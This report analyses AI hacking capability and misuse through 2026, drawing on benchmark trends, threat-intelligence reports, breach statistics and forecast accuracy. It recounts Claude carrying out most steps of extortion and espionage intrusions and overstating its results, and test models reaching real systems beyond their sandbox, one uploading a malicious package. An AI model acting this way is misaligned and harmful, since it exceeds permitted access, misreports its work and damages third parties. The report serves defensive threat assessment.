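The gap between two models can depend on the setup they share, and Naptime is an extreme case. In Meta's original setup, replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 Turbo raised the single-attempt score on buffer overflows by 0.01. Adding Naptime's tools to GPT-3.5 Turbo raised it by 0.03, and making both changes raised it by 0.70. Almost all of that gain required the better model and the better tools together, so it makes little sense to divide it between them.

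Token budgets have a similar effect. Suppose that with 2.5 million tokens an older model scores 10% and a newer one 20%, and that each doubling of the budget adds 3 points for the older model and 6 for the newer one. With 50 million tokens, they would score about 23% and 46%. The newer model's lead would grow from 10 points to 23, so the size of the lead depends on the budget.

Even so, comparing models in the same setup can show which is better if the comparison covers a wide range of token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models started succeeding with fewer tokens and, on the hacking tests, improved faster with additional tokens. The newer models were therefore generally ahead with both small and large budgets, and only the size of their lead was uncertain. The paper recommends reporting scores across the whole range instead of at one limit.

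AISI found that the trend was 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every five months with the smaller budget, it would double roughly every three with the larger one. The spring 2026 jump might therefore have looked even bigger with more tokens.

Token prices differ between models. Mythos Preview cost several times as much as Opus 4.6, according to Fort. If the newer model in the example cost four times as much per token, equal spending would buy a quarter as many tokens, or two fewer doublings, and its 23-point lead would shrink to 11. Newer models use fewer tokens on tasks they can solve, which partly offsets the higher price.

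The ability to use a large budget is arguably part of hacking skill. AISI says that, until late 2025, many models stopped improving early in a run because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. Buying more tokens alone would not have fixed these problems.

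## What reached real systems, and when

For most of the period from 2022 to 2026, attacks on real systems lagged well behind test results. Test scores measure what a model can do when someone gives it a target and pays for its tokens. A real attack also needs someone who wants to carry it out and can get access to a capable model.

### Misuse in 2023 and 2024

The first detailed public accounts came in February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft reported on five hacking groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups had used its models to translate documents, look up public information, find coding errors and do basic programming. Microsoft's companion report, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), found no significant attacks that relied on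 language models. In an assessment that same winter, the NCSC judged that attackers of every kind were already using AI to some degree.

Little had changed by the end of 2024. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) said the company had disrupted more than 20 operations since January, some of them propaganda rather than hacking. It reported no meaningful breakthrough in creating new malware. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) found that Gemini was saving state-backed hackers time but had not given them new abilities.

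These reports fit the test results of the time, when models showed little ability above beginner level. But a company can only report the misuse it detects of its own models. Companies also published few such reports before 2024, so the lack of reports from 2023 is weak evidence that attackers weren't using AI.

### The extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The criminal directed the operation, while Claude searched for vulnerable systems, collected login details, helped choose which data to take and used victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand.

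People did much less in the campaign that Anthropic reported three months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per intrusion. Claude also overstated its results, for example by reporting login details that did not work.

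Some outside researchers doubted this account. *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Goodin, 2025) quotes Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group, who did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers had not invented anything new. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for. Anthropic first wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

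The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. If Claude ran 90 routine scans and people made ten difficult decisions, Claude would have done 90% of the steps but perhaps little of the skilled work. Without the logs, outsiders can't tell how close the campaign was to this example.

Still, the campaign is consistent with the test results. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months later, never finished The Last Ones. An unaided test ends when the model gets stuck, but in a real campaign a person can supply the missing step. A skilled group could therefore carry out complete attacks with a model that could not complete one alone.

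Two campaigns are also weak evidence of how common such attacks were. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Mandiant found attackers using AI inside victims' networks, but did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

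A sudden change in attacks is not, by itself, evidence of better AI. Criminals who break into networks often pass their access to a second group, which carries out the extortion. The median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the drop to closer cooperation between criminal groups, with the first group often installing the second group's software during the break-in.

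### Break-ins during tests, summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reached real outside systems during security tests. Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four of these cases. The testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Google's Gemini gained access to three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September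 2026). CNN reported a similar case involving a Meta model.

These incidents partly answer the objection that tests are artificial. The models broke into some weak outside systems that nobody had built to be solvable, and they did so without an attacker guiding them.

These incidents are poor evidence of how skilled the models were. The companies' public accounts do not give a success rate, and an agent with internet access can reach a huge number of systems. If one system in a thousand has exposed login details, an agent that tries a thousand systems has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. An older model might have done the same with the same access. The incidents also depended on the testers' mistakes and on the models' willingness to ignore warning signs, so the fact that they all happened in one summer does not show that ability jumped then.

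### September to December 2026

When Martin wrote on 22 September, attacks had not risen to match the record number of software fixes. This was still true on 3 November, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, although the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and dated it to September.

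One possible reason for the change is that attacks take time to discover. Mandiant reported that the median time between a break-in and its detection in 2025 was 14 days, and 122 days for espionage. Investigators then need more time to work out whether the attacker used AI.

The statements may also have measured different things. If AI-assisted attacks started at 1% of all attacks and increased fivefold while other attacks stayed constant, the total would grow by only 4%, and someone tracking the total would see little change.

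Much of the autumn's activity involved ARTEX, an open-source agent scaffold for penetration testing (attacking systems at their owners' request to find weaknesses). In an alert of 13 November, republished in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said that various attackers had been misusing ARTEX since at least August. The tool let people with little technical skill attack many targets at once, and in some intrusions attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

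The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, extended the warning to AI attack tools in general. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) It said campaigns against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement, had been under way since at least October. Constantin (2026) points out in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the notice names no victims. The notice also gives no count of incidents. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

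In these warnings, the FBI dated the earliest activity it knew of, first for ARTEX and then for a broader set of campaigns, while the NCSC dated the start of a rise. The dates they gave, August, September and October, therefore do not mark three separate increases.

### Japan's breach reports

Japan has the most detailed public figures. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) counts businesses' reports of personal data leaks through unauthorised access.

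| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

Between May and September, the monthly count grew by an average of about 17% a month. At that pace, the commission would have received roughly 180 reports in the first 16 days of October, but it received 830. Growth had begun well before October, since Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 for the fiscal year to March 2026, or about 105 a month.

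Xinhua calls the 2026 figures incidents, but the commission counts reports, and one break-in can produce many reports. When a business outsources its data handling, both the business and the contractor may report the same leak. If a break-in at one contractor led to reports from the contractor and 50 clients, 13 such break-ins would account for all of October's excess over the earlier trend. The commission's table does not give the number of separate break-ins, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from duplicates. Breaches through contractors were a growing problem by December, when Nippon.com published *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026).

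The commission also files each report under the month it arrived, not the month of the break-in, so some of October's reports may concern earlier attacks that companies found only after news of other breaches prompted them to check. Businesses must report suspected leaks as well as confirmed ones, and almost a quarter of October's reports gave no number of people affected, compared with 3% of April's.

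More reporting of minor incidents can't explain the whole rise, though. Reports of leaks affecting more than a million people increased from five in September to 22 in about half a month. Duplicates may have inflated this figure too, but companies are unlikely to have overlooked such large leaks in the spring and started reporting them in the autumn. On the other hand, the counts exclude most financial and telecommunications companies, so they miss some incidents.

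It is even less certain how much of this was due to AI. *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the Japanese attacks as powered by AI tools, but the commission's table doesn't record how the attackers worked. The figures are good evidence that reported breaches rose sharply, but weaker evidence that AI-driven breaches increased.

### Why attacks lagged behind ability

The strongest models were hard for attackers to use. Tidy reports in *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'* that Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos Preview so that governments, technology companies and banks could secure their systems. Companies can also monitor the models they run, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, as Anthropic did in both 2025 campaigns.

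Developers lose most of these controls when they release a model's weights, because anyone can then run a private copy and remove its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The estimated lag depended on the type of test. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's puzzles, a lag of four months. On the network range The Last Ones, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the puzzles, but on the network range it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than puzzles. It also made no special effort to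 get the best results from the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can be a large gap in ability. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four months behind has a horizon about 55% as long as the leading model's, and a model seven months behind has one about 36% as long.

The lag fits the timing of the autumn attacks fairly well. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and an open model matched it on puzzles in June. ARTEX followed in July, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), and misuse began by August, a month before the rise reported by the NCSC began. This sequence suggests a link, but neither the NCSC nor the FBI has said that GLM-5.2 caused the rise. The NCSC also blamed illegally resold access to AI models, which could let attackers use newer closed models without waiting for an open equivalent.

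If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published a commentary arguing that Mythos Preview was one of a class of models likely to spread rather than a single breakthrough that could be contained. But AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jumps of spring 2026.

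### Spread or a jump in ability

The autumn attacks look more like existing ability spreading than new ability arriving. According to Martin, the NCSC said the weaknesses were all familiar and the AI agents' tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. The agents' advantages were speed, persistence, thoroughness and low cost. ThreatRoundup reports that people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. If attackers had suddenly gained the ability that GPT-6 Astra showed on Zero Energy, investigators might have expected more attacks that used new flaws or defeated well-secured networks. Researchers, not attackers, reported the PHP flaws of that October.

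Falling prices can cause a rapid rise in attacks even if the best models don't improve. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker needs to gain an average of $8,500 per success to break even with Opus 4.6, but only $119 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro is weaker, so its success rate would probably be lower. But even at 0.1%, the attacker would need only $1,190 per success, which makes many smaller organisations worth attacking.

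The number of ARTEX installations also grew quickly. The FBI's November alert reported more than 1,600 control consoles visible on the internet. A later count in The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), summarised by ThreatRoundup, found 8,427 consoles in data collected from June to late November. About 90% first appeared after 8 October, when ARTEX disappeared from GitHub. The second figure covers nearly six months and may include consoles that had since gone offline, so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth over a few weeks. Some consoles belonged to researchers and security testers, whose interest probably increased when ARTEX became news.

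Publicity may have increased the number of recorded attacks as well. After the FBI published ARTEX's telltale signs, organisations could search their records for them and recognise intrusions they would previously have mistaken for ordinary automated scanning. The NCSC described the current tools as noisy and easy to detect, so official counts probably include a larger share of these attacks than of quieter ones. But the rise the NCSC recorded began about two months before the FBI's first alert, so that alert cannot have caused all of it.

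Spread and a jump in ability can also occur together. If open models trail closed ones by a fairly constant few months, a jump among the closed models will reach everyone else after that delay. The autumn rise could then be a delayed effect of progress made the previous winter. Running ARTEX on the same network with open models from 2025 and from mid-2026 would help test this. If the older models did nearly as well, the tool and its low cost would explain most of the rise, but if they failed, better open models would explain much of it.

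Over the longer period, the misuse record reflects growing ability. In 2023, state-backed hackers used models to translate documents and fix code, and by 2025 Claude was doing much of the work in real intrusions. Cheaper access to GPT-4 would not have produced that change, because GPT-4 could not reliably carry out a long series of steps. But only a few companies' reports cover the time in between, so the record can't show whether ability grew steadily or in jumps.

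## Whether early results gave useful warning

Real attacks lagged behind test results by months, so anyone who could tell from the tests what was coming had some time to prepare. From 2024, several groups published predictions with dates. They were nearly always right that ability would rise, but they often underestimated how fast and had little success predicting when models would pass a particular threshold.

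### Forecasting Cybench from release dates

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast scores on Cybench, the set of 40 professional-level puzzles, in two steps. They began with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into an Elo rating, a system best known from chess. The ratings of the best models had risen over time in almost a straight line:

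rating = a + b × release date

They then fitted an S-curve that converts a model's rating into a benchmark score, using results from models they had run on Cybench with a simple agent:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + d × rating)))

Ratings based on people's general preferences don't measure hacking directly, but ratings and release dates were public for nearly all leading models, while the amount of computing used to train them often was not. The method had also predicted past results fairly well for 38 models on six tests of general ability. Its typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores directly from release dates. However, some of those checks covered only two months, while the Cybench forecast covered almost a year.

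The forecast for January 2026 was 55% with a simple agent and 66% with the best published agents. The best public score at the end of 2025 was 82%, and Anthropic later reported 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Even the higher forecast was 16 to 23 points too low.

The real scores arrived at least six months earlier than the forecast implied. Under the two formulas, the odds of success grow by a constant factor each month. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% around December 2026, which required the odds to rise from about 1.9 to 9 in 11 months, or roughly 15% a month. At that pace, scores would have reached 82% in about July 2026 and 89% in about November.

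The predicted date for 90% was also wrong by more than the stated uncertainty. The 95% interval ran from April 2026 to April 2029, but in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 35 of the 40 puzzles that Anthropic ran. Its score on the full set would have been below 90%, at 87.5%, only if it had failed all five of the others. That is unlikely, so the true date was probably about two months before the interval began.

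The error in the Cybench forecast was more likely in the link between a model's general rating and its Cybench score than in the forecast of the ratings themselves. If ratings had simply risen faster than expected, the same method should also have predicted too low a score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Pimpale and colleagues predicted 87% by January 2026, and the best score at the end of 2025 was about 81%. This comparison isn't conclusive, because SWE-bench scores may have been close to a ceiling. Pimpale and colleagues also noted that few people had tried to build good agents for Cybench, so the older scores probably understated what those models could do.

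They also warned that the forecasts might be too conservative because they did not account for reasoning models. A reader in February 2025 therefore had reason to expect faster progress, but no estimate of how much faster.

### A survey and a scenario

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. Most of those with experience in AI were early in their careers. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for the best Cybench score at the end of the year was 62%, which was 20 points too low. The group underestimated progress even though half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

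The best score at the time of the survey was 35%. The median forecast implied that the odds of success would triple in a year, but they rose more than eightfold. Different testers produced the scores, so some of that rise may have come from better agents.

The respondents did much better on other subjects. Their median forecasts were almost exact for machine-learning research problems and difficult mathematics, 13 points too low for computer use, and 7 points too high for SWE-bench. The error on Cybench therefore doesn't seem to come from underestimating the pace of AI progress in general.

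Epoch AI suggests two explanations, based on the few dozen respondents who gave reasons. Some called Cybench hard but didn't work out what the existing trend implied. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might attract scrutiny. If the second reason was common, the 62% was partly a forecast of what companies would publish, and respondents may have expected the models themselves to do better.

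The most accurate of these Cybench forecasts came from AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman within a few years. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), published with the scenario in April 2025, predicted scores of 80% in December 2025 and 100% a year later.

| Forecast | Made | Cybench prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | Start of 2025 | 62% at the end of 2025 | 82% |
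| Pimpale and colleagues, simple agent | February 2025 | 55% in January 2026 | 82% |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best agents | February 2025 | 66% in January 2026 | 82% |
| Dean | April 2025 | 80% in December 2025 | 82% |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best agents | February 2025 | 90% in December 2026 | Probably passed in February 2026 |
| Dean | April 2025 | 100% in December 2026 | Reached on 35 of the 40 puzzles in February 2026 |

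Dean forecast the score of the best model inside any company, with ten tries at submitting each flag, which is a slightly easier target. Under those conditions, the true figure for December 2025 was probably well above 82%, so this forecast was also too low.

Dean also predicted the growth of AI's "hacking horizon", which is how long a team of five top professionals would take on tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate at no greater cost. The horizon would grow from 10 minutes in December 2024 to 50 minutes a year later and five hours in December 2026. Nobody has measured AI against such teams, so these lengths are hard to check, but the growth rate is easier to compare with other estimates. The prediction implies a doubling time of 5.2 months in 2025 and 4.6 months in 2026. This is close to the 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026 and much shorter than the 8 months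 it had estimated in November 2025.

The same table of predictions implies that the leading Chinese company would trail the leading American one by about 11 months at the end of 2025 and about six months at the end of 2026. AISI's estimate of the gap between open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and the best closed models also fell between 2025 and July 2026. The two comparisons cover slightly different groups of models, but the prediction that the gap would shrink seems to have been right.

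This does not mean that people should simply have trusted AI 2027. In April 2025 it was one of many scenarios, and much of it concerned events that had not happened by December 2026 or that nobody could check. Dean had fitted an S-curve to Cybench scores, as had Pimpale and colleagues, and their forecasts for roughly the same date were 14 percentage points apart. A reader could reasonably have taken 55% to 80% as the plausible range. That whole range was far above the 35% to 40% of late 2024, yet even 80% turned out to be too low.

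### The NCSC's three assessments

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a qualitative forecast for the following two years. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, mainly by helping attackers deceive people and research their targets. It expected that finding flaws, building exploits and moving between machines would still depend on human expertise. AI would give skilled attackers minimal help in moving between machines and would give novices no help. The NCSC considered more advanced uses unlikely before 2025.

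This was accurate for 2024. It looks less accurate for the second half of 2025 because of the extortion and espionage campaigns that Anthropic reported, though those two cases may not have been typical. The NCSC had also assumed no major AI breakthrough, and advised readers to keep reviewing that assumption.

The next assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, appeared on 7 May 2025. The NCSC judged that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would still need to take part. Eleven months later, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones without help, and within 19 months two models had broken into Zero Energy.

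Those successes do not strictly contradict the NCSC, because they took place in simulations with no active defenders. In the attacks of autumn 2026, people reportedly still chose the targets and supervised the tools. But the claim that attackers would need skilled people looks much weaker, at least for an attack that starts inside the network.

When the NCSC called such attacks "unlikely", it was also using a term that means a probability of roughly 25% to 35% in British intelligence assessments. It added that "technical surprise is likely". Someone who read "unlikely" as "not worth planning for" would have been more reassured than the assessment justified.

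Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that in autumn 2026 the agency thought it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. It also expected attackers to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure in the same period. It is too early to judge these predictions, but they are much stronger than those of 2024.

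Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, gave a shorter-term warning on 3 November. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) quotes him as saying that the country faced "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. The NCSC later dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, so at least part of what Horne was warning about had already begun. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave a better warning in June, which Martin also reports. It said of AI's effect on hacking, "The timeline is not years, it is months." This warning came about three months before the September rise, although "months" is vague enough to cover many outcomes.

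The NCSC's prediction that AI would make existing methods faster and more effective, rather than invent new ones, has held up well since 2024. In the year to August 2026, according to Constantin, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that earlier in 2026 the NCSC made a related forecast that attackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. The autumn attacks already looked somewhat like this.

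### Risk ratings at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

AI companies had more information than any outside forecaster because they could test models before release. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, rated cybersecurity risk as low, medium, high or critical. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating would rise from low to medium during 2025. OpenAI gave its deep research agent a medium rating that February.

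A revised framework in April 2025 dropped the two lower levels. "High" now meant roughly that a model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. "Critical" meant it could do something similar against many hardened real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

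In its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published in November 2025, OpenAI said that the model was below High but that it expected its models to cross the threshold soon. Eleven weeks later, in February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model rated Critical, and Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating at its launch in November.

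OpenAI's November 2025 statement was an accurate forecast, though OpenAI was predicting its own decision. The ratings are less useful as advance warning, because a company assigns them when it already has the model. The Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and its success on Zero Energy were two assessments of the same model, so the rating did not predict the success the way a forecast based on an earlier model would have.

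Google DeepMind built advance warning into its framework by setting an alert threshold below each dangerous level of ability. In mid-2025, its technical report on Gemini 2.5 said that the Pro model had reached the alert threshold for giving attackers significant help with high-impact attacks, but not the dangerous level itself. The company thought a model might reach that level within months.

The alert came about ten months before Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. But it concerned Google's own models, which were not the first to show the strongest abilities. On ExploitGym in spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was far behind Mythos Preview. Outsiders can take an alert about one company's model as a sign that the whole field is getting close to these abilities, but they can't use it to predict which company will reach them first.

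| Warning | Date | Later event | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's alert threshold | Mid-2025 | First complete run of The Last Ones, April 2026 | About 10 months |
| OpenAI expects to reach "High" soon | November 2025 | OpenAI treats a model as "High", February 2026 | 11 weeks |
| OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" | February 2026 | First complete run of The Last Ones, April 2026 | 2 months |
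| Five Eyes warning of "months" | June 2026 | Rise in AI-assisted attacks, from September 2026 | About 3 months |
| OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" | September 2026 | AISI publishes Zero Energy results, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Horne warns of a rise in incidents | November 2026 | Rise in AI-assisted attacks, from September 2026 | None; about 2 months late |

Only Google DeepMind's alert came more than about three months ahead. Three months is enough time to install security updates and restrict access to important systems, but usually not to replace old ones. Matching warnings to events is also partly a matter of judgement, since most of the warnings did not name the event that followed.

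### AISI's surprise at Zero Energy

AISI had years of results, early access to many models and its own trend lines, so it was probably better placed than any other public body to predict when a model would defeat a hardened network. Yet Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy tests, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

AISI does not seem to have published a predicted date, so it is hard to say how large its error was. But its surprise suggests that it was right to be cautious earlier about predicting thresholds.

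The time needed to build a test may have contributed. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that models can complete roughly doubled in the five months AISI spent on Zero Energy. A range twice as hard as anything models could do when work began would be within their reach by the time it was finished. AISI presumably allowed for some progress during construction, but it would have had to allow for much more to keep the range difficult for a year or two.

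### Weak results as a limit or a lower bound

From 2023 to 2025, people who studied the same weak results drew opposite conclusions. Sceptics thought the failures showed real limits, and could point to the 11-minute limit on Cybench, Rohlf's objections to the GPT-4 exploit study, Meta's low scores, and company reports that AI was saving hackers time without giving them new abilities.

This argument was reasonable, and much of it was correct about the models of the time. Malicious groups had strong reasons to use any new abilities, so the absence of such abilities from the misuse reports was some evidence that the models lacked them.

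The opposing view was that a test result is only a lower bound, because a model that fails a task might succeed with different tools, a larger budget or other instructions. For example, on the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues scored about 33% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple agent, while the best published agent known to use that model scored 62.2%. In hacking, Google's Project Naptime and Palisade's re-tests of InterCode had shown by the end of 2024 that some low scores were due more to the test setup than to the model.

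People can take the lower-bound argument too far and use it to dismiss any failure. Better tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, and extra time did little for Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. Those models had reached limits that better testing would not easily have removed. The argument also doesn't show how far a model's true ability is above the lower bound.

The main disagreement was about future models, and the sceptics had weak evidence about those. Even a genuine failure by GPT-4 can reveal little about a model released 18 months later. To infer a lasting limit, sceptics needed reason to think that the cause of the failure would persist, such as evidence that newer models got stuck at the same point. By late 2024, newer models were solving puzzles that older ones could not, which was some evidence against a lasting limit. The NCSC's assessments had a similar weakness. In 2024 the agency gave good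 reasons why exploit development then depended on human experts, but less reason to think that this would continue.

### Informative and misleading signs

Partial progress was one of the more useful early signs. In 2024, o1-preview got enough intermediate steps right on Cybench to suggest that models were only a few steps from solving many of the puzzles, and models solved nearly all of them within about 18 months. Similarly, models could usually cause a crash before they could write exploits that took full control.

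The order in which models passed AISI's difficulty tiers gave longer warning. A model first completed an expert task a year before Mythos Preview succeeded on most expert attempts. One success on a small set of tasks is weak evidence by itself, but models had already been progressing through the easier tiers. Together, these results made further improvement on expert tasks the most likely outcome, though they did not show that a model would succeed on most attempts within a year.

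Re-tests with better tools were useful to defenders because attackers can improve their tools too. But the re-tests were weaker evidence of how quickly the next models would improve.

Scores of zero on all-or-nothing tests were the most misleading. In the simple model of a 32-step attack, where one failure ends the run, an AI that is 80% reliable on each step completes four steps on average and almost never finishes. An AI that is 90% reliable has half the error rate and completes 8.7 steps on average, but still has about a 70% chance of failing all of ten runs. A chart of completed attacks would probably show zero for both. For GPT-5.2-Codex in late 2025, the 80% on Irregular's single tasks was a better sign of later progress than the zero on CyScenarioBench.

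Some early results misled people into overestimating AI hacking ability. Anyone who took GPT-4's 87% success rate at exploiting published flaws at face value in April 2024 might have expected a wave of automated attacks that year. The rise in OpenAI's scores on contest puzzles from 27% to 76% in late 2025 also looked more alarming than Irregular's test results for the same model. Counting only the warnings that came true makes early results look more reliable than they were.

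### What readers could have known at the time

At the end of 2024, a careful reader could have known that models were solving harder puzzles than a year earlier, that several old scores had been far too low, and that Google's Big Sleep had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite. This evidence was enough to expect further improvement and start repairing old systems. How fast models would improve was much less clear. Few people had yet fitted trend lines to hacking results, and Cybench forecasts made in the next few months differed by 25 points.

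A year later, readers had much better evidence of how fast AI hacking ability was growing. Cybench scores had beaten nearly every forecast, Anthropic had reported the espionage campaign, and OpenAI had said its models were nearing the High capability level. Readers could reasonably have planned for major changes within a year. But AISI's published doubling time was still 8 months, which gave little indication of the April 2026 results. Readers also could not easily have foreseen that skill at building exploits would rise so much faster than the general trend.

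By August 2026, public results showed that models could complete attacks on small, weakly defended networks and exploit some well-protected software. Readers could have expected successful attacks on hardened networks to follow, but they had no intermediate scores from which to estimate when. AISI published GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy on 1 December, together with the two Astra models' successes, so the failures could neither warn nor falsely reassure the public beforehand.
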